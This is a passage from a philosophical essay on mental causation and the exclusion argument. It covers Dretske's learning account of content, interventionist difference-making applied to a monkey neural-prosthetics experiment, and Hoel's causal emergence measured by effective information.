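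Dretske's defenders can reply that when we mention what a state represents, we are referring to the past facts that caused the behaviour. Ludwig asks why we don't mention those facts directly. One answer is that we seldom know them. Clyde's neighbour can say that Fido hid because he thought Clyde was drunk, without knowing how Fido learned to recognise the signs. This reasonably explains why people talk about beliefs, but it makes the meaning more like a label for a cause than a cause. "Sunburn" is a label of this kind, since it tells us where the burn came from. The skin peels because of the damage, and would peel the same way if a sunlamp had caused it.

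Ludwig's other objection is that beliefs do not have fixed effects. If a man believes that someone has insulted him, he may insult them back, hit them, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on his other beliefs and desires. C, by contrast, acquires its content by coming to cause one kind of movement, so its content could not explain a different movement later. Dretske might reply that learning gives a belief a flexible role that depends on the creature's other states, but reinforcement would then have to be sensitive to what all these states are about. Ludwig doubts that it could be, because reinforcement responds only to stimuli that reach the animal.

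A more radical response is to deny that reasons have to be causes. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* examines Dretske's claim that "the thermostat turned the furnace on because the room temperature dropped" is like "the duke stood up because the queen entered the room". Dutch has separate words for a cause (*oorzaak*) and a reason (*reden*), and a Dutch speaker choosing between the conjunctions *doordat* and *aangezien* would use a different one in each sentence. On this view, the English word "because" obscures the difference, and a reason can help to explain an action without causing it. But this leaves Dretske's question unanswered, since a Dutch speaker can still ask whether the duke would have stayed in his chair if he hadn't believed that the queen was coming in.

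### A rat without a past

Suppose that, by an extremely unlikely accident, matter came together to form an exact physical copy of the trained rat. Donald Davidson imagined such a copy of himself, created when lightning struck a tree in a swamp. If we put the copied rat in the Skinner box and turn on the light, it will press the bar, because its nervous system is just like the original's. But the copy has never been trained. None of its internal states has gained control of a movement by indicating something, so on Dretske's account none of them represents anything. The two rats behave identically even though their states differ in meaning, which suggests that the meaning makes no difference, just as a coin's value makes no difference to a vending machine that also accepts the worthless disc.

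Ludwig gives a related case. If we were convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still explain what they did by their reasons. This is especially clear if we imagine being that person. If they opened a window, they might say they wanted fresh air, and it would be odd to tell them that they couldn't have wanted anything because they had no history. Ludwig concludes that people who ask for someone's reasons are not asking about the distant past.

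One reply is that the two rats' identical-looking behaviour has different explanations. C causes pressing in the original rat because the rat was trained, but in the copy it does so by accident. Similarly, if a fire weakens a roof beam and the beam breaks under the next winter's snow, the fire helped to cause the collapse. A beam left in exactly the same condition by some other cause would also have broken, but that doesn't mean the fire did nothing.

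This reply defends the history well. The copy does show that the training affects today's behaviour only through the changes it left in the rat's brain, but the same is true of the fire and the beam. The reply works less well for meaning, because it does not make it easier to believe that the copy has no thoughts. If the copy has thoughts, a state can mean something without a history, and Dretske is wrong about what meaning is. If it has none, the two rats move in the same way although only one has thoughts.

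### The same tone after a different history

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, and his student Henry Potter claim a larger role for history. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) starts with bacteria, which swim towards certain food chemicals because their ancestors survived by doing so. They say the chemical *means* something good to the bacterium. They argue that learning adds to this kind of meaning in animals with nervous systems, and that neural patterns have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean" to the whole organism.

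Potter and Mitchell's later paper, *Beyond Mechanism* (2025), calls this semantic causation. They wrote it partly in response to optogenetics, a technique that lets experimenters activate chosen neurons in a living animal. If switching on a few cells reliably makes a mouse feed, they argue, those cells are only a triggering cause of feeding, and have this effect because of how the rest of the nervous system has developed. They draw on Dretske and on Peter Tse's idea that a neuron's connections set the criteria for its firing.

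The same paper distinguishes two kinds of meaning. A lamprey moves away from a large looming shadow and towards a small moving object. These stimuli have what Potter and Mitchell call pragmatic meaning, which lies in the responses that evolution has attached to them. Other states are semantic, because they register how things are without committing the animal to any action. A perceptual state of this kind is available to many parts of the brain and gets its meaning from the animal's own experience, stored in its synapses.

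The Transmitter's account of the 2025 paper illustrates semantic causation with reversal learning. An animal learns that a tone comes before a reward, and it approaches when it hears the tone. The experimenter then pairs the tone with punishment, and the animal learns to avoid it. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, receives the same input from the auditory cortex as before but now responds differently. A computer simulation can ensure that the input stays the same. *Basal ganglia role in learning rewarded actions and executing previously learned choices* describes a simulation in which the same stimulus was present in all 500 trials. One action earned a reward in the first 199 trials, and a different action did so after that. If a model like this lastingly changes its choice, the stimulus cannot explain the change, so the explanation must lie in changes that earlier trials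 made to the model.

Reversal learning shows that a signal alone doesn't fix the response. This counts against identifying the cause of a behaviour with a few active cells, but few philosophers on either side of the exclusion argument would do that. The physical cause in Kim's argument can include the synapses, which change between the first training and the second, so the animal is in a different physical state when it hears the tone. The example therefore supports the weak claim that a different history, and so a different meaning, would have led to a different response. It doesn't show that meaning has any power beyond that of the altered synapses. Potter and Mitchell may not be claiming more than this, since they say that thoughts are patterns of neural activity and have effects in the normal way. But then "solely" is too strong, because a pattern that released no neurotransmitter would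 have no effect on the next cell, whatever it meant.

Rumana objects to calling the connections causes. In her view, a neuron's connections explain how a response is *possible*, whereas its firing explains how the response actually happens, and using one word for both can be misleading. Potter and Mitchell can answer that the connections pass the interventionist test, since changing them changes the response. The choice of word matters less than whether the meaning is anything more than the connections and their effects.

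Mitchell answers in The Transmitter that "the meaning of a pattern just is the causal effects it has". This removes any mystery about how meaning could have effects. But if the tone's pattern means danger *because* it leads to avoidance, we can't then explain the avoidance by saying that the pattern means danger.

### When use gives a state its content

Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, develops this difficulty into a general argument. Output theories hold that a state's content depends on its effects, or in other words on how the creature uses it. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, for example, an internal state corresponds to something in the world, as a map does. There are many possible ways of reading the map, and the right one depends on what natural selection or a similar process has preserved the users of the state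 for doing. Bernache's argument is short:

1. A state acquires its content through the way the creature uses it.
2. So the creature's use of the state comes before the content.
3. So the content cannot explain why the creature uses the state in that way.
4. So the state may well have effects, but its having content is a by-product of them.

Bernache grants that these states represent things and that each has a definite content. He objects that the content comes too late to make a difference to what the states cause. The argument does not depend on content being abstract, or on the problem Stich raised about which content a state has.

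Input theories, which derive content from what causes a state, avoid this problem. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske held that a state's content depends on its origin, not its effects. But an input theory has to explain why a state's effects should suit its content, as when a state caused by food makes an animal approach the food. Dretske's later account of learning explained this well, since reward connects C to pressing because of what C indicates. But by then he needed C's function to allow for error, and C acquires its function through use. Ludwig's 1993 objection is therefore very close to Bernache's. Representation, which can be wrong, arises only after the connections it is supposed to explain. Indication comes early enough to explain them, but an indicator can't be wrong and indicates too many things at once.

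The philosopher Robert Cummins and his colleagues would say that a state has content before the system uses it. They think it makes sense to count a neural network's early responses during learning as errors, as we do, only if the input patterns already have content that the network has not yet learned to use. Bernache agrees that the responses are errors but denies that the patterns need content. A rat that presses the bar in the dark gets no food, and that seems enough to make the press a mistake.

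In another reply, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski apply the interventionist test to internal maps. Suppose a rat has a map of a maze in its brain. If we alter the map, the rat takes wrong turnings, and if we then move the walls to match the altered map, it finds its way again. They conclude that the similarity between the map and the maze is a cause of the rat's success. Bernache objects that the same is true of parts that represent nothing. If we file down a key, it no longer opens its lock, and if we alter the lock to fit, it works again, but the key does not represent the lock. This is a fair objection to treating similarity as a sign of content, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski are right that success depends on the match. Similarly, whether the burned woman's foot gets any relief depends partly on whether she is right about where the tap is. But a false belief would move her legs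 just as well, so the match explains where her movements get her and not why she makes them.

Bernache's second step may also be too weak to support his conclusion. A coin has value because people accept it, and its value is part of why a shopkeeper accepts it this afternoon. This is not circular, because the value comes from other occasions when people accepted such coins. Similarly, C might acquire its content through training on Monday, and that content might help explain why the rat presses the bar on Tuesday. The argument shows at most that content cannot explain the uses that created it. A sceptic will say that the connections are enough to produce Tuesday's bar press, but that is the exclusion argument, and Bernache's was supposed to be separate.

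The trouble with this defence is that the shopkeeper knows what the coin is worth. She takes it because she believes other people will take it from her. The cells that receive C's signal have no beliefs about what C means, and they respond to its neurotransmitter much as the vending machine responds to the coin's size.

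## A monkey's plan to reach: one intention, many firing patterns

Small changes in C's signal would often have no effect on what happens next. Some philosophers think this explains how a mental state can be a cause. Their usual example is a monkey experiment at the California Institute of Technology, where neuroscientists hoped to build devices that paralysed people could control by planning a movement.

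### Reading a plan from eight neurons

For *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, Musallam and colleagues (2004) implanted electrode arrays in three monkeys, mostly in the parietal reach region. Activity there seems to represent the goal of a reach rather than the movements of the arm, and it occurs even when an animal plans a reach in the dark without carrying it out.

Each session began with ordinary reaches. The monkey touched a green spot in the centre of a screen and kept its eyes on a red one. A cue then flashed for 300 milliseconds at one of several positions. The monkey had to remember the position for 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, until the green spot vanished, and then reach to where the cue had been. After about 30 reaches in each direction, the computer had a record of how the neurons fired before each kind of reach.

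In the second part, the monkey saw the same cues but did not have to move. The computer worked out which target the monkey was planning to reach for from 900 milliseconds of activity during the waiting period, and put a cursor there. If the computer chose the right target, the monkey got a drink. If the monkey moved its hand while it was waiting, the trial ended.

In one session, the computer used eight neurons from the reach region and chose correctly among four targets in 64.4 per cent of 250 trials, where guessing would give 25 per cent. In another, it chose correctly among six targets in 63.6 per cent of 275 trials. With 16 neurons from the premotor cortex, which lies further along the route to the muscles, it chose correctly among eight targets 67.5 per cent of the time. Philosophers sometimes mistakenly attribute the 67.5 per cent figure to the reach region.

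Musallam and colleagues show one neuron that fired during the wait in both kinds of trial. It also fired a burst around the time of the reach on ordinary trials, but not on cursor trials. The computer was therefore reading a plan, not a movement. Philosophers call this plan an intention, although a monkey cannot report whether it was aware of having one.

The same plan can occur with many different patterns of firing. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), point out that very different sequences of spikes can have the same average rate. If we divide the 900 milliseconds into one-millisecond slots, a neuron that fires nine times can do so in about 10²¹ ways.

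More direct evidence comes from sessions of the experiment in which the size of the cue signalled whether the monkey would get orange juice or water, or a larger or smaller drink. The neurons distinguished the reach directions more sharply when the monkey expected the reward it preferred. In a later analysis, a computer used the firing to identify whether the monkey expected the better reward, and was right about 85 per cent of the time. So a plan to reach left for juice and a plan to reach left for water have measurably different firing patterns.

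### Swapping one pattern for another

Woodward's *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008) uses this experiment to discuss the exclusion argument. On his interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces the tradition behind this account to R. G. Collingwood in 1940, and the idea also appears in a standard textbook on experimental design.

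Much depends on what counts as an intervention. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether coffee keeps students awake. If she only observes them, she may find that coffee drinkers stay up late because they have essays to finish. Woodward's definition has four conditions:

1. The intervention causes a change in X. She gives some students coffee.
2. It overrides the usual causes of X. A coin toss, and not an essay deadline, decides who drinks.
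3. It affects Y only through X. She must not wake the students in order to hand them the cup.
4. It is independent of any other cause of Y that does not act through X. She must not give out the coffee only on noisy nights.

No human being has to carry out the intervention. A gust of wind could do it, if it met the conditions.

Now suppose that a monkey's reach region can be in one of four patterns:

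| Pattern | Plan | Where the hand goes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | reach left | left |
| L2 | reach left | left |
| R1 | reach right | right |
| R2 | reach right | right |

On Monday the pattern is L1 and the hand goes left. If someone had replaced L1 with L2, the hand would still have gone left. To change the plan from left to right, they would have had to replace L1 with R1 or R2, and the hand would then have gone right. Of the six possible swaps among the four patterns, four change where the hand goes, and the same four change the plan.

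The plan therefore passes Woodward's test. The neural pattern also passes, since some changes to it, such as from L1 to R1, alter the reach. But someone who knows only the plan can predict the direction as well as someone who knows the pattern.

Musallam and colleagues recorded firing patterns but did not swap one for another. Testing the effect of a swap directly would require writing a chosen pattern into the brain, as some experimenters have begun to do. The success rates in Musallam's study also don't show that every "left" pattern leads to a left reach, though the errors may only reflect how few neurons the computer could use.

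### The pigeon and the scarlet card

The philosopher Stephen Yablo offered a simpler case in 1992. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet card and pecks. Yablo thinks it pecked because the card was red. By the reasoning of the exclusion argument, the card's being scarlet was enough to produce the peck, so its being red played no causal role. But citing scarlet as the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card. Yablo holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what the effect requires and no more.

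The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies express this idea as two conditions. F makes a difference to G if and only if:

1. in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present; and
2. in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

They illustrate the conditions with a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because patients who take 100 milligrams stay ill. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because patients who take 200 milligrams recover. "At least 150 milligrams" meets both, so taking at least that much made the difference.

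The monkey's plan to reach left meets both conditions, since its hand goes left when the monkey is in L1 or L2 and does not go left when it is in R1 or R2. L1 meets the first condition but not the second. If L1 had been absent, the monkey might have been in L2, and its hand would still have gone left. So the plan is a difference-making cause of the reach and its realiser, L1, is not, even though L1 was enough to produce the reach. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

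List and Menzies do not claim that a higher-level cause always excludes a lower-level one. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, the card's being scarlet, not its being red, would cause the pecking. Both levels can also be causes. Suppose that L1 is the only "left" pattern likely to occur, and that L2, which would occur only in unusual circumstances, would leave the hand where it was. The plan and L1 would then both meet the conditions for causing the reach. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, so philosophers cannot establish it by analysing the concept of a cause.

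### Which alternatives count

Whether L1 made a difference depends on what would have happened without it. List and Menzies assume that the monkey would have been in L2. But if an experimenter had silenced the neurons active in L1 and no other "left" pattern had replaced it, the hand would not have gone left, so L1 would have made a difference.

List and Menzies defend their choice by appealing to how people use the word "cause". In an example they borrow from David Lewis, a strong letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job, so another candidate takes a job in a distant city, marries someone there and has children. Years later a descendant of that marriage dies. Without the letter, this person would never have lived or died, but we hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because many small changes along the way would have broken the connection. List and Menzies think that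 we expect a cause to keep producing its effect when circumstances change slightly, and that researchers who study minds or economies expect a higher-level cause to do so when its realisers change. This is a plausible account of how people choose among causal statements, but a sceptic will reply that it does not tell us what moved the monkey's arm.

Weslake's *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* raises another objection. The evidence that every physical event has a sufficient physical condition also seems to be evidence that it has a physical *cause*. If L1 was not a cause of the reach, it is unclear what the physical cause was.

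The most natural physical candidate for the cause of the monkey's reach is a less detailed firing pattern. List and Menzies say that each intention has its own pattern of average firing rates, and this pattern seems to meet their two conditions as well as the intention does. The monkey's case therefore gives us a reason to prefer a coarse description to a fine one, but not yet a reason to prefer a mental description to a neural one. An identity theorist can say that the plan is the coarse pattern. The plan and the pattern would differ only if the same plan could occur with different average rates, perhaps in another monkey.

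How we describe the effect matters too. Musallam and colleagues found that the monkeys reacted faster when they expected the reward they preferred. Suppose L1 is the pattern for a left reach with juice to come and L2 is the pattern for a left reach with water to come. Swapping them would not change where the hand goes, but it might well change how soon it starts moving. The plan to reach left is therefore too general to explain why the hand reached the target so quickly.

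Woodward agrees with List and Menzies only in part. *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, a chapter on Menzies's work, describes how Woodward and Menzies disagree about the role of proportionality in defining causation. On Woodward's 2003 definition, a variable with four values, L1, L2, R1 and R2, causes the reach if some change in its value would change the reach. This view seems more sensible because it avoids the conclusion that the firing of the monkey's neurons did not cause its arm to move. Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of this kind succeeds, and writes that she would bet on Woodward's if she had to choose one.

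### Changing the plan without changing the brain

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner thinks that interventionism makes matters worse for mental causes. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009), turns Woodward's 2003 definitions into an exclusion argument of their own. Applied to the monkey, it runs as follows:

1. The plan causes the reach only if an intervention on the plan is possible.
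2. Such an intervention must be independent of any cause of the reach that does not act through the plan.
3. The neural pattern is a cause of this kind. It causes the reach, and it does not do so by causing the plan, because the plan supervenes on it.
4. So an intervention on the plan would have to change the plan independently of the neural pattern.
5. That is impossible. "Left" cannot become "right" while L1 stays as it is.
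6. So the plan does not cause the reach.

The argument assumes less than Kim's does. It requires only that the neural pattern be one of the causes of the reach, not that it be sufficient for it, and it needs no premise that rules out overdetermination.

But a test this strict can also rule out the physical cause, as LePore and Loewer said of the burn. If we hold the plan fixed, we can only swap L1 for L2 or R1 for R2, and neither swap changes where the hand goes. A test that rules out both the plan and the firing pattern probably holds the wrong thing fixed.

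Woodward replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), arguing that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to control for. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013), reconstructs the revised definition of an intervention, which allows an intervention on X to also change whatever X supervenes on. When we test whether X causes Y, we hold the other causes of Y fixed, but not the physical bases of X and Y. We can therefore change the plan from left to right and let the firing pattern L1 become R1 or R2, as it must. The hand then goes right, so the plan is a cause of the movement.

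Woodward supports the change with the example of total cholesterol. It is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which helps prevent it. If a patient has 3 units of the first and 1 of the second, her total is 4, and it cannot rise to 5 while both stay the same. So nobody would investigate the effects of total cholesterol by trying to hold both parts fixed. Similarly, researchers testing a drug do not try to vary its visible properties while keeping its chemistry constant.

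### Two hypotheses that no experiment can separate

Baumgartner accepts that the revised definition allows mental causes, but he thinks its supporters gain less than they hoped. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, and a drug's visible properties reduce to its chemistry. In such cases there is only one cause under two descriptions, so neither can distort a test of the other. But List, Menzies and other non-reductive physicalists say the plan is distinct from its neural base. When two distinct causes vary together, a careful experimenter would normally worry about which was responsible.

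He thinks the pigeon example does not help either. Red covers a range of hues, brightnesses and saturations, and scarlet is one region of that range. A plan and a firing pattern may not be related in this way, because they can vary along different dimensions. For example, plans to reach differ in their targets, whereas patterns also differ in the timing of their spikes.

Baumgartner's most serious objection is that the revised definition assumes epiphenomenalism is false and so gives us no evidence against it. The epiphenomenalist holds that only the firing pattern causes the reach, while the rival hypothesis is that the plan and the pattern both cause it. An experiment could distinguish these hypotheses only by changing the plan while holding the pattern fixed, which supervenience rules out. Yet the revised definition always counts the plan as a cause.

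Woodward holds that causal structures differ only if they differ in what we could manipulate. On his view, the two hypotheses are two ways of drawing one causal structure, and it makes no sense to ask which is true. Baumgartner responds that, if this is only a matter of how to draw the diagram, we could just as well adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would remove the arrow from the plan.

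Woodward and Baumgartner both have a point, and how much Woodward's answer helps depends on what one wants from mental causation. An identity theorist can easily accept it, since they think the plan and the firing pattern are a single cause. It is less useful to someone who thinks the plan has powers of its own, because Baumgartner shows that even on the revised definition, the plan's influence on the arm runs entirely through the motor cortex from the first step.

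The situation changes if a mental state depends partly on things outside the brain. Dretske's trained rat and its accidental copy have identical brains, but their brain states differ in meaning. This allows a test that supervenience seemed to forbid, which is to change the meaning while keeping the brain the same. Meaning fails the test because both rats press the bar. Weslake examines a version of the exclusion argument for philosophers who think mental and physical properties are less tightly linked than most of this debate assumes. He concludes that interventionists can answer it, but only in a way that exposes a weakness in their theory.

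### Making a difference and producing an effect

Kim would not accept any of this as an answer to his argument, because he requires a cause to produce its effect, and he calls production "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". On Monday, L1 set the monkey's arm in motion. L2 would have produced the same movement, but it did not occur, and on this view what it would have done cannot make the plan a cause or L1 any less of one.

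List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. Kim cites Elizabeth Anscombe, but she treats it as a basic notion and leaves it undefined. Woodward once suggested that C produces E if E would follow C across a wide range of circumstances. By that definition, contraceptive pills would produce a man's failure to become pregnant, even though he would not become pregnant without them. Difference-making, by contrast, is what researchers look for in randomised trials, and knowing what makes a difference allows people to control what happens.

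This reply is right that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it, as the pills show. But Kim could agree, and point out that the pills play no part in the man's not becoming pregnant, whereas L1 sends signals that reach the muscles. People also understand what it means for a hammer to drive in a nail, even if they cannot define production.

Woodward (2011) offers a way to respect that intuition in *Mechanisms revisited*. He argues that accounts of causation in terms of physical mechanisms cannot replace difference-making, but that we can capture part of the appeal of these accounts by considering how difference-making relations are organised in space and time. Activity in the monkey's reach region makes a difference to activity in the premotor cortex, which makes a difference to the motor cortex, and so on to the muscles. On this reading, "L1 produced the reach" means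 that L1 began such a chain. If the next cells in the chain would have responded in the same way to L2, then the feature of L1 that made a difference to them is one that L2 shares.

Kim could insist that production requires more than this, for example that each link must pass energy to the next. But muscles contract on stored energy, as Russo points out, so by that standard neither the monkey's plan nor its motor nerves would produce the reach.

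## A four-state system: can the larger scale have more causal power?

The monkey's plan looked like a good cause of its reach because it left out differences between firing patterns that had no effect on where the hand went. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much leaving out such differences can strengthen a cause. In 2013, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, he argued that a system's larger scale can have stronger causal relationships than the smaller scale on which it supervenes. If he is right, the finest physical details sometimes don't have all the causal power.

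### Effective information

Hoel's measure is called effective information. To find it, a researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often, records which state comes next, and calculates the mutual information between the settings and the results. Mutual information alone does not show what causes what, but here the researcher chooses the first state, so nothing else can explain the connection. Hoel compares the procedure to a randomised trial in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016).

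If a light bulb is always on when its switch is up and always off when the switch is down, the effective information is 1 bit. If the bulb fails to light one time in five when the switch is up, it drops to 0.61 bits, as Hoel explains in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*. A dial with 256 positions that controls 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits of effective information.

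The formula is

EI = Σ p(s) × Σ P(t|s) log₂ [P(t|s) / P(t)]

where p(s) is how often the researcher sets state s, P(t|s) is the probability that state t follows s, and P(t) is how often t follows overall. The inner sum measures how much difference it makes to set s rather than choose a state in the usual proportions.

### The calculation

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it goes to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and from state 4 it always stays there. If a researcher sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time. For state 4 this is because it only follows itself, and for each of the others it is because 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4.

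When she sets state 4, the probability that state 4 follows rises from 1/4 to 1, which is worth log₂ 4, or 2 bits. When she sets state 1, the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 each rise from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth log₂ (4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The same goes for states 2 and 3. The average is

(0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

States 1 to 3 can be treated as a single state, A, and state 4 as B. Each always leads to itself. If the researcher sets the system to A half the time and B half the time, the effective information is 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than at the smaller scale. Hoel calls this kind of gain causal emergence.

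The gain is possible because effective information is the product of size and effectiveness. Size is the logarithm of the number of states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each setting has one certain effect that no other setting shares. Grouping the states halves the size but raises the effectiveness from about 0.41 to 1.

Grouping states can also increase effective information in a deterministic system. In the published version of the paper, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), Hoel gives a system in which states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, while state 4 again leads to itself. The fine scale has only 0.81 bits, because someone who finds the system in state 1 can't tell which of the three states came before. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 again gives 1 bit. If each of the four states led to a different one,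 the effective information would be 2 bits, and no grouping could improve on that.

### Two different experiments

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the gain comes from a change in the experiment. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he discusses a system of eight states, in which seven lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. Hoel's method gives this system about 0.54 bits at the fine scale and 1 bit after grouping. Aaronson calls this "a normalization issue".

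The four-state system shows what he means. A researcher who sets the four fine states equally often sets A three times as often as B. When Hoel moves to the larger scale, he sets A and B equally often, so he has changed the settings as well as the scale. The effective information is as follows if we keep the settings the same at both scales:

| How often the researcher sets each state | Four fine states | A and B |
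|---|---|---|
| 1/4 each (so A 3/4, B 1/4) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 each for 1, 2 and 3, and 1/2 for 4 (so A 1/2, B 1/2) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, setting the system to state 1 raises the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 from 1/6 to 1/3, and setting it to state 4 raises the probability of state 4 from 1/2 to 1. Each setting doubles the probability of each possible next state, so each gives exactly 1 bit. The scales differ only if we compare the top left figure with the bottom right one.

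Aaronson also gives a general reason to expect this. Anyone who knows the fine state can work out the grouped state, but not the other way round. So if the settings match, the fine state must predict the future at least as well as the grouped state does.

Hoel replies that matching the settings leads to absurd results. Each position of a light switch corresponds to a vast number of arrangements of atoms. If we had to set every arrangement equally often, we would need to count them to find out how strongly the switch controls the bulb. This is a good reason not to use the first row of the table for light switches, but it doesn't apply to the second row, where we start from the larger scale, set A and B equally often, and then look at the fine states. The answer is 1 bit however the researcher divides A's half of the settings among states 1, 2 and 3, so she doesn't need to count the fine states.

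Hoel also says that a better criticism would be that nobody has proved that effective information is the best or only measure of causal strength.

### Grouping as a code

Hoel's other defence uses Shannon's idea of channel capacity. The capacity of a noisy telephone line is the most information per use that it can carry reliably if the sender chooses the best mix of signals. Hoel treats a system as such a line, with the researcher's settings as the signals sent and the states that follow as the signals received. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, but a sender who uses all four states equally often gets only 0.81 bits through, because the receiver cannot tell the first three apart.

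Grouping works like an error-correcting code. Sending twelve binary digits through the four fine states takes six steps, with a high probability of errors, while using only A and B takes twelve steps, with no errors. Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the maximum effective information it has under any such description, and says that the finest description of many systems does not use all of it.

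The comparison explains well why grouping helps. But capacity is a property of the line, and a sender can reach it with the fine states by choosing them in the right proportions, or by using only states 1 and 4. Hoel accepts that causal capacity cannot exceed Shannon's capacity. So the larger scale is useful for choosing settings, but it adds no influence that the fine states lacked.

In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee of the California Institute of Technology note that calculating capacity shows which signals a sender should choose, but an inexperienced sender may choose others. Similarly, a brain may not spend equal time in each of its larger-scale states. They conclude that Hoel has described potential causal emergence, and that whether a system realises it is a question for experiment. Hoel allows for something like this when he says that nature may push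 a system around in a pattern that suits one scale better than another.

### Grouping states that behave differently

States 1, 2 and 3 of the four-state system have identical effects, so it doesn't matter which one the researcher uses to produce A. Hoel's method can also group states whose effects differ. In Eberhardt and Lee's three-state example, state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.2, state 2 leads to state 3 with probability 0.1, and state 3 never changes. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises the effective information from 0.6787 bits at the fine scale to 0.6788 bits, which counts as causal emergence.

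In the grouped description, setting the system to "1 or 2" leads to state 3 with probability 0.15. But a researcher can only do this by setting it to 1 or to 2, and then the probability is either 0.2 or 0.1. Eberhardt and Lee think total cholesterol, Woodward's example, is a variable of this kind. They also imagine two fine-grained states, one that kills a caged animal and one that leaves it alive. Grouping them gives an average effect of a half-dead animal, which neither state produces.

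They also found that the result can depend on how often a researcher records the system's state. In another of their three-state systems, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 half the time, and Hoel's method groups those two states. If the researcher records only every second step, the method keeps all three states separate, although the system is the same. They say most systems have this problem, but the four-state one does not, because its transition probabilities over two steps are the same as over one.

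Their remedy is close to Yablo's idea of proportionality. A larger-scale cause should group fine states only if the differences between them are irrelevant, or nearly irrelevant, to the effect. A goalkeeper can ignore most details of the kick if she only needs to know whether the ball will go left or right, but not if she needs to know exactly where it will cross the line. How coarse the cause can be therefore depends on the effect we are asking about, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that all states are equally likely.

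### More power, or a better description

Hoel writes that causal emergence occurs when the larger scale exceeds the smaller in the "efficacy, informativeness, or power" of its causal relationships. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst accepts the claim about informativeness but rejects the one about power. He argues that effective information measures how reliably we can bring about an outcome under a certain description, and that we learn from this about causal explanations, not new causal powers.

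His main reason resembles Baumgartner's argument about the plan and the firing pattern. Nobody can set A without setting state 1, 2 or 3. If setting A had more power than setting its fine state, something should also differ at the fine scale. But the intervention and the system are the same, and only our description has changed.

Dewhurst doesn't think this makes the larger scale a fiction. He compares it to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a real pattern, a regularity that a short description captures but a list of every detail would obscure. Whether one description is more efficient than another is objective, so A can be a real pattern without doing anything beyond what its fine states do. Dewhurst's view fits the matched figures in the table well.

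### Hoel's revision of 2025

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, concedes that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on setting every state equally often. He now starts from two features of causes. Determinism measures how reliably a cause leads to one effect, and specificity measures how far different causes lead to different effects. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score for a scale is

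determinism + specificity − 1

For the four fine states, determinism is about 0.41 and specificity is 1, so the score is 0.41. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises the score to about 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. Hoel then divides this total of 1 among the scales, attributing 0.41 to the fine scale, 0.17 to the first grouping and 0.42 to the second.

This changes Hoel's answer to the exclusion argument. In the original theory, the scale with the most effective information could exclude the others, even the fine scale, a result he now considers counterintuitive. In the new theory, the larger scales add to the fine scale's contribution instead of replacing it.

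Hoel still recommends equal settings but says that the gain no longer requires them. In the four-state system, if the researcher sets A and B equally often at both scales, the fine scale scores 0.5 and the larger scale scores 1. But the new score is the information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. Both scales have 1 bit here, so the larger scale scores twice as high only because its maximum is half as large. The revision therefore answers Aaronson's objection, but by measuring how close a description comes to its maximum information instead of how much influence there is. Kim could agree that the larger scale reaches its maximum and still ask what A does that states 1, 2 and 3 do not.

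Hoel accepts that the gain vanishes if the fine scale has no uncertainty and no two causes share an effect. Fundamental physics may turn out to be like that, in which case the gain would reflect the limits of our models. He answers that this would hold only for a model of the entire universe, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. This is a reasonable defence of using larger scales in science, but a weaker defence of mental causation, because the sceptic's claim was about what moves the arm, not which models people can test.

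### What the parts predict separately

Nobody can set a brain to each of its states, since even twenty neurons, each either firing or silent, have more than a million joint states. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that data often leave many of a system's states unobserved. It also describes an alternative by Fernando Rosas and others that does not require choosing a grouping first.

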